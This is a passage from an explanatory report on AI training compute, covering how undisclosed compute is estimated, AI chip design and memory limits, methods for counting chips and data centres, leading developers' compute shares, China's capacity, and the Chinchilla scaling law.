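Speed gives a similar clue. Chips must read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, so fast output suggests a small model. But speed can also mislead, as with Beam, where a small companion model drafts tokens and makes output 1.9 to 3 times faster without changing Beam's size. Even with a correct parameter count, estimating the compute would still require guessing the number of training tokens.

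Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median over all benchmarks. To test the method, it left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

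The method overestimates the compute of any model that is more efficient than those used to fit the curves, as newer models usually are. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, because they also gain capability from the computation they do while answering. Researchers cannot use these estimates to study how capability depends on compute, because the calculation already assumes a relationship between the two. Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database so that researchers can remove them.

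A model's release date narrows down which chips its developer could have used, and the developer's total computing capacity sets an upper limit on the training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of that capacity for five leading developers. A developer never gives all its capacity to one training run, so the limit is usually well above the compute actually used.

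These clues can give different estimates. The middle of the cluster-based range for GPT-4.5 is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI obtained from benchmark scores. The cluster-based figure deserves more weight because it does not depend on how efficient OpenAI's methods were. Epoch AI's database has three confidence levels, meant as 90% intervals: within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It puts GPT-4, whose chips and training duration are known only from secondhand reports, in the widest interval.

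### The trend and what drives it

The growth rate of compute is much less uncertain than most estimates for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Compute for the five largest models at any time has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so a threefold error in one model's estimate barely changes the growth rate.

An error that grows over time is more serious because it distorts the estimated growth rate. If RL went from almost nothing to as much compute as pre-training in two years, and the estimates left it out, they would be too low by a factor of 2 at the end of that period. True growth would then be about 7 times a year when estimated growth was 5 times. There is also little data for the most recent part of the trend. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about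 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Not every new model follows the trend, either. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute by fitting separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip, using data from 2018 onwards. It used the logarithms of the three yearly growth factors to calculate each one's share. Multiplied together, the factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, which is below the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, because many models lack data on one or more of the factors. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, because only 22 models had figures for it.

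That split predates the estimate of 5 times a year. A rough update can use Epoch AI's newer figure for the length of runs, 1.4 times a year, keep the old one for chip speed, and assign the rest of the growth to the number of chips:

| | Yearly factor, older data | Share | Yearly factor, rough update | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 40% | 2.5 | 58% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% | 1.4 | 21% |
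| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% | 1.41 | 21% |

The 2.5 is what remains after accounting for the other figures, so it includes any change in utilisation and any error in those figures. It has some independent support. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year. That is close to the 3.6 times a year that the update requires from the number and speed of chips together, although a training run need not fill a data centre or stay within one.

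In the update, the increase in the number of chips accounts for more than half of the growth in training compute. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, entirely because of more and faster chips.

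## What specialised chips contribute

Faster chips account for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, by the rough update above. That figure counts only arithmetic speed. When chips generate text, for users or during RL, their speed depends more on memory and on the links between chips, and recent generations have improved more at this work than in FLOP/s.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An ordinary processor, or CPU, uses much of its area for circuits that speed up a single, varied stream of instructions, for example by predicting which instruction will come next. An AI chip replaces most of those circuits with arithmetic units that all do the same operation on different numbers. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of a CPU and 80 times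 the energy efficiency. A program whose next step keeps depending on earlier results, such as a compiler, would leave most of the arithmetic units idle and run faster on a CPU. AI agents run such programs constantly, so Nvidia pairs its newest AI chips, Rubin, with its own CPUs to speed up the agents' tool calls.

### The limits that AI hardware removes

A general-purpose arithmetic unit uses more energy fetching instructions and numbers than doing the arithmetic. Matrix-multiplication units avoid most of this overhead by taking in two small blocks of numbers and doing all the multiplications between them at once. Multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks takes 8,192 operations but requires fetching only 512 numbers. Nvidia first included such units, which it calls Tensor Cores, in the V100 in 2017. The V100 did about 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, six times as many as the 2016 P100, though the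 chip was only a third larger and its transistors were hardly any smaller.

Once the arithmetic units became faster, they had to wait for data. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how each later Nvidia design added a part to fix the bottleneck the previous one exposed. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added a unit for moving blocks of numbers between memory and the chip, and its successor, Blackwell, added a small memory for accumulating results.

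Halving the number of bits in a number format roughly doubles a chip's arithmetic throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and also halves the data that the chip has to move. Shorter formats are less accurate, however. Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent only eight different sizes of number, so each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that adjusts those eight sizes to the group's range.

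The B300, the chip in Beam's GB300 systems, gives up 64-bit speed for 4-bit speed. It does 1.5 times as many 4-bit FLOP per second as the earlier B200, but its speed on the 64-bit numbers that weather and physics simulations need fell from about 37 trillion to little more than 1 trillion FLOP per second. In tests by SemiAnalysis, GB300 systems achieved up to 65 times the performance of H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when only the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Switching to 4-bit numbers therefore raised performance by a factor of about 1.5, although it triples the chip's peak speed.

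A processor has room for only a little memory, so a model's parameters have to be stored outside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of short wires. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and it reads 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35, so any speed-up from the H100 to the H200 on the same software comes from memory. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected HBM shipments to estimate how many chips the industry can make.

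Large models also need more than one chip, and the links between chips can then limit speed. An H100 exchanges up to 900 GB a second with the seven others in its server, but a typical network connection to other servers carries only about 50 GB a second. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 Blackwell chips at 1,800 GB a second each, but each rack needs liquid cooling and draws more than 100 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis measured up to 55 times the performance of H100s on a rack of GB200s, the version before the GB300, when each user received 75 tokens a second, although the gap in peak 8-bit FLOP/s is only 2.3-fold. According to SemiWiki's summary of these tests, the links matter less at the very highest speeds per user, because the few users served at once then fit on eight chips.

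### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

A B300 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit FLOP per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 560 FLOP for each byte read. Engineers compare this ratio with the number of operations a task does per byte, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* calls operational intensity. A task that does fewer than 560 operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle, and one that does more leaves memory bandwidth unused.

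Consider a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, stored in 8 bits each. To generate a token for one user, the chip reads all 100 GB and does the usual 2 FLOP per parameter, which here is also 2 FLOP per byte. Reading takes 12.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.04, so the arithmetic units are busy less than 0.4% of the time. If the chip serves several users together, it can use each parameter for all of them after reading it once:

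| Users served together | FLOP per byte | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.5 ms | 0.04 ms | 80 |
| 32 | 64 | 12.5 ms | 1.4 ms | 2,560 |
| 281 | 562 | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 12.5 ms | 44 ms | 22,500 |

Up to 281 users, adding another user barely slows the others. Beyond that, the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit, and each added user slows everyone's output. In the first two rows, doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double the output, but doubling its FLOP/s would not change it.

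A mixture-of-experts model needs far more users to reach this balance, about 6,000 in Beam's case. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, but different users' tokens need different experts, so with many users the chips have to read nearly all 501 billion. Reaching the balance takes about 750 users per chip on an eight-chip server, but only 84 per chip on a rack of 72 chips that share the experts. This is the main reason fast links across a whole rack help such models so much.

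The calculation so far leaves out the users' own text. Chips store intermediate results for all earlier tokens, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the conversation for every new token. DeepSeek-V3, whose KV cache is unusually compact, needs about 70 kilobytes per token. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request in a set of real coding-agent sessions had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Those input tokens would take up 10 GB. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, so it would be full at 28 such conversations, a third of the 84 it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

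Storing the cache is still worthwhile. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that in AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark built from such sessions, chips can reuse more than 95% of the stored context from one request to the next. At 95%, a request of 142,000 tokens leaves only about 7,000 to process, so reusing the cache avoids about 95% of the arithmetic on the input.

Unlike text generation, pre-training processes millions of tokens at once and uses each byte it reads from memory thousands of times, so its speed is usually limited by the chips' arithmetic and the links between them. Reinforcement learning (RL) consists largely of generating text, which helps explain why it can use so little of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

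### Nvidia, Google and Amazon compared

The makers' specifications describe fairly similar machines. The figures for Rubin are those that Nvidia announced in January 2026.

| | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit FLOP/s (trillion) | 4,500 | 17,500 | 4,600 | 2,500 |
| Peak 4-bit FLOP/s (trillion) | 13,500 | 50,000 | not listed | 2,500 |
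| Memory (GB) | 288 | 288 | 192 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 22 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 8-bit FLOP per byte read | 560 | 800 | 620 | 510 |
| Chips in one linked group | 72 | 72 | 9,216 | 144 |

Rubin has almost four times the 8-bit speed of the B300 but less than three times the memory bandwidth and no more memory, so software has to batch more users' requests together to make full use of it. The makers differ most in how they connect their chips. Nvidia's switches let any chip in a rack send data directly to any other. Google connects each TPU to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data may need several steps to reach a distant chip. The grid extends cheaply to thousands of chips and suits the regular traffic of pre-training, but switches are better for the irregular traffic between experts in mixture-of-experts models.

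Google's and Amazon's chips do better against Nvidia's in tests of performance per dollar than their peak figures suggest. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that Google's Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when all three ran Qwen 3.5 397B in 8 bits, though the test used single requests instead of long agent sessions. Faisal reports that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in preview results on AgentX. Chen and colleagues found that only Vera Rubin, Nvidia's Rubin-based system, cost less than Trainium3 per unit of work. Nvidia (2026) reports that Vera Rubin also led the agent results of another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints.

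Such results partly reflect prices. Trainium3 has 61% of the B300's memory bandwidth. If both chips used their bandwidth equally well, Trainium3 would have to cost about 27% as much as the B300 to deliver 2.28 times the performance per dollar. Chen and colleagues credit both Amazon's cheap supply chain and the chip's design, which reaches its full memory bandwidth even on small transfers. Amazon also doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Competition can therefore raise performance per dollar without any advance in technology, and an estimate of technical progress should exclude that part of the gain.

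### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but that it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. With jumps like this, the yearly rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. One doubling is 59% a year if spread over a year and a half, but 26% if spread over three years. Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, which is a safer basis for projecting several generations ahead.

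The number format can change the result just as much. According to Epoch AI, the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies it was about 100 times as fast. That is close to 93, the ratio of the H100's 16-bit speed to the P100's 32-bit speed. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, the H100 is only 47 times as fast, so the gain per dollar drops from 17-fold to about 8-fold, or from 60% to 41% a year. The larger figure is right for a developer who switched from 32 to 16 bits, but a developer can make that switch only once.

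Where electricity limits computing more than money does, performance per watt matters more than performance per dollar. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year.

### Counting agents instead of FLOP

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to account for what FLOP/s misses by comparing chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with chip sales to calculate the previously mentioned growth in capacity for agents, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute.

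If both kinds of capacity are set at 1 at the start of the year and no chips went out of use, these two figures mean that the new chips added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agent capacity. For each FLOP/s, the new chips could therefore run 3.6 / 1.6 = 2.25 times as many agents as the average chip already installed.

Memory bandwidth cannot explain this difference, since a B300 has about a quarter less bandwidth per 8-bit FLOP/s than an H200. The specifications of the two chips give very different ratios depending on what limits the work:

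| What limits the work | B300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 8-bit on both | 2.3 |
| Arithmetic, 4-bit on the B300 | 6.8 |
| Reading parameters, 8-bit on both | 1.7 |
| Reading parameters, 4-bit on the B300 | 3.3 |
| Memory for stored conversations | 2.0 |

Any gain from the B300 beyond its 2.3-fold rise in 8-bit compute must come from 4-bit numbers or faster links. An index that counts the 4-bit gain assumes that developers serve their models in 4 bits. If they keep to 8 bits to preserve accuracy, they don't get part of the measured growth in capacity.

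The growth estimate also depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that uses such as chatbots and computer-operating agents differ greatly in how much arithmetic they need per unit of memory bandwidth and capacity. If growth is 4.6-fold for one kind of agent, it could therefore be noticeably higher or lower for another, even on the same chips.

Direct measurements suggest that the index is, if anything, an underestimate. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200, a ratio of 41, or 18 when measured per 8-bit FLOP/s. But such ratios can exaggerate the difference between chips, because AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts only the agents that a system serves while meeting set service targets. An older chip that barely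 meets the targets with one or two agents gets a very low score, although it might serve many more at a slightly slower pace. The installed chips in Li's comparison also included many Blackwells by late 2025, so the average installed chip was already better than an H200.

The direction of the result is well supported, but the exact factor of 4.6 depends on the workload. This factor is the more relevant figure for estimating how many agents a company can run or how many RL attempts it can generate. FLOP is still the better measure of pre-training compute, where arithmetic remains the main limit.

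### Transistors, design and number formats

Nvidia's specifications allow a rough split of the gain in peak speed. The P100 did 21 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The B200 of 2024 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP per second with 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimetres. This 420-fold increase is the product of four factors, and their logarithms give each one's share:

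| Source of the gain, 2016–2024 | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors (more per square millimetre) | 5.2 | 27% |
| More silicon per chip | 2.6 | 16% |
| More 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 7.8 | 34% |
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 4.0 | 23% |

Most of the third factor comes from matrix-multiplication units, though a higher clock speed also contributes. The share attributed to smaller transistors is probably too low, because they also use less energy per operation, and a chip this dense would overheat without that saving. Even with it, the B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 300 for the P100.

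The latest step in this series, from the H100 to the B200, differs considerably from the average. Peak speed at each chip's shortest format rose 4.5-fold. The new 4-bit format contributed a factor of 2, and joining two pieces of silicon into one chip contributed about another factor of 2. Higher transistor density contributed a factor of 1.3, while 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor fell by about 12%. More silicon costs more, so it adds less to performance per dollar than to performance per chip. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten number formats further now that chips support 4 bits. Without shorter formats, peak speed per chip would have grown 1.8 times a year between 2016 and 2024 instead of 2.1 times.

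### AI in chip design

AI already helps design chips, but the published gains are for parts of a chip. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to design small arithmetic circuits and reported that one of them, an adder, was 25% smaller than an equally fast adder made with standard design software. Nvidia's H100 generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way.

Google's work on chip layout is better known and more disputed. In 2021 its researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Google has used the system for several generations of TPU, and said in 2024 that wires in the blocks it laid out for the sixth generation were an average of 6.2% shorter than in human designs. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and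 found that older techniques often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego team hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips and had used much less compute. Google's use of the layouts in real TPUs is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show whether the best conventional tools would have matched them.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses language models to write and improve programs, found unnecessary bits to remove from a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip. None of these results translates directly into FLOP/s per dollar, and 6% shorter wires would account for only a small part of a 30–50% annual gain. A new chip usually takes two years or more to go from design to mass production, so any larger contribution from 2026 models would appear mainly in chips sold from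 about 2028.

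## Counting the chips, data centres and money available

Using more chips accounts for over half of the growth in training compute in the rough update above, but nobody publishes a full count of the chips. Outsiders estimate the total from chip makers' revenue, suppliers' shipments, customs records, satellite images and company accounts. Each source has different gaps, and most of the known errors were found when two sources conflicted.

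### A common unit

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean anything, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems does about 5,000 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 2.53 H100s. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips had been sold by the end of 2025. Together they amount to 8.6 million H100-equivalents, or 43% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then.

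The unit ignores memory, links between chips and 4-bit speed, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip types, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For the H100 and H200, known together as Hopper, revenue of about $126 billion at about $30,000 a chip gives 4.2 million chips.

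Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two differences partly cancel, so the model's total in H100-equivalents is only about 7% below Huang's. But this is not a fully independent test of the model, because Epoch AI raised some of its Hopper price assumptions partly in response to Huang's figures.

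The method needs more guesswork for Google's TPUs. Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing, and neither company publishes the price. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and that Broadcom's gross margin is about 60%, which implies a price of $5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. Epoch's median estimate of the price is $12,000, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

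According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. A rough calculation from revenue gives a similar number of chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter. If custom chips made up 65% of that and Google bought 90% of them, as in 2025, Google spent $9.8 billion, enough for about 814,000 chips at $12,000 each. The close match is partly luck, because those shares and that price may no longer hold. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom also began shipping a newer TPU and OpenAI's first chip that quarter.

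Revenue is little help in estimating chip numbers when a company makes chips for its own data centres, as Amazon does with Trainium. Epoch AI first estimated that 2.5 million Trainium2 chips existed at the end of 2025, based largely on the size of two Amazon sites. Amazon then disclosed that there were 1.4 million, so Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller chipmakers, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

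### Suppliers and customs records

Chips that don't appear in sales figures still need memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and advanced processor manufacturing each chip designer uses. For Amazon, this kind of evidence gave a better estimate than its data centre buildings did. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging capacity to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, which is consistent with Amazon's later total of 1.4 million over two years. Packaging evidence is less reliable on timing, because packaging happens well before delivery and the lag varies.

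Customs records show which countries import chips. Epoch AI combined them with estimates of domestic production and found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The records do not show the true destination of smuggled chips. They also do not identify who uses the chips, and a company can rent chips in another country without importing any.

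### Data centres seen from above

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It counts the cooling units and their fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. From this it calculates the power of the computing equipment, known as IT power. It then divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to estimate the number of chips.

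OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is an example of how these steps work. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Some of that power goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's default ratio of total power to IT power is 1.4, which leaves 105 megawatts for IT. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of other equipment, so a building filled with GB200s would hold about 50,000 of them, or 127,000 H100-equivalents.

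Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external cooling. Building permits help, since they usually list backup generators and often planned buildings. However, plans change, and some local governments do not publish permits.

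Many smaller sites also escape notice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a site-by-site count from 2025, covered only 10–20% of existing capacity. It found that the computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Epoch AI's current database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Calculating this share requires the total from chip sales, so adding up known sites cannot replace the sales estimates.

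The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI.

Satellite images also show how long construction takes. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites in the database. Much of the capacity that will open in the next two years is therefore already visible as cleared land or unfinished buildings, though companies sometimes pause work, as Microsoft did on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

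### How much the leading developers use

Chips must be installed before they can run, so the number running lags the number sold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares these totals with the amount of compute the leading developers were using.

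OpenAI's share is the best documented because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. The estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, is 1.64 million.

The spending method divides the amount a company spends on renting chips by the price of renting one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. A year has 8,760 hours, so Anthropic was renting 3.58 billion / (1.95 × 8,760), or about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

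For the end of 2025 the evidence on Anthropic conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo credits it with 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many cheaper Amazon and Google chips. The memo is also one company's estimate of a rival. Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo but gives the result a wide range:

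| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | not given | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.6 million. That is 22% of the world's running AI compute with a one-quarter delay, or 30% with a two-quarter delay. Epoch AI gives the range as 20–30%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are less certain because they depend on a guess that each lab gets about half of its parent company's chips. Still, the five labs together probably used less than half of the total. The rest runs systems such as recommendation systems for social media and advertising, image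 and video generators, and smaller developers' models.

These shares were already changing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A frontier developer's computing power can therefore grow faster than the industry's for a time if the developer takes a larger share of the chips.

### The money

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, so spending must account for the remaining factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7. Company accounts support this estimate, since the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 57% of the growth in compute sold, and better performance per dollar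 accounts for 43%.

Capital spending is easy to find in company filings, but it is hard to estimate how many chips it buys because it includes buildings and equipment that have nothing to do with AI, and companies pay for some of it long before any chip is running. Bogaart and colleagues put total capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. As a rough check, CRN reports that Broadcom and its financial partners closed a first round of $35 billion for a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic.

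In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At $1.30 an hour each, a typical price for long contracts in 2025, $10 billion would rent 3.5 million H100-equivalents for a quarter, but at $2 it would rent only 2.3 million. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so spending grows faster than compute when chips are scarce.

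These sums far exceed the developers' profits. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

### How a developer divides its compute

A developer uses its chips for final training runs, for R&D compute such as experiments and trial runs, and for serving users. In the best-known split, OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget, or $8 billion, on research and training together. That share amounted to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training that year.

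Few developers report spending on final training runs separately from the rest of their R&D compute spending. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed more when they went public, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its conclusion on their figures. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI, so the exact proportions may not apply to OpenAI.

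A simple calculation suggests that one large training run would take up only a small part of a year on 900,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4, in 16 days, or about 4% of a year. Even a run five times as large would take less than a quarter of the year. Most of the remaining time is available for experiments, synthetic data and runs that developers never release.

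### China's gap

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an unusually detailed view of Chinese capacity. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that by August 2026 three buildings held 81,000 H100-equivalents and used 170 megawatts. A fourth should raise the total to 104,000 in late December.

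Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives Horinger's capacity as 7% of Colossus 2's. That figure matches the December projection; the buildings running in August come to about 5%. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, versus about 890 for OpenAI's fleet, so China needs nearly twice the power for the same computing. The estimated cost of $6.4 billion is not evidence of Chinese prices, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site.

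China has a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page estimates that this campus, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of Colossus 2's capacity. Single sites are a poor guide to national totals, since a country can spread its chips over many places. By the customs-based estimate, China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022.

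China's own production is further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, when worldwide sales exceeded 10 million. The US Commerce Department put the number of Huawei chips at 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. The main limit is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026.

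## Gains from pre-training: size, architecture and data

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the standard answer. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

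L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it.

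The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and repeated the fit:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The DeepMind team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The published constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

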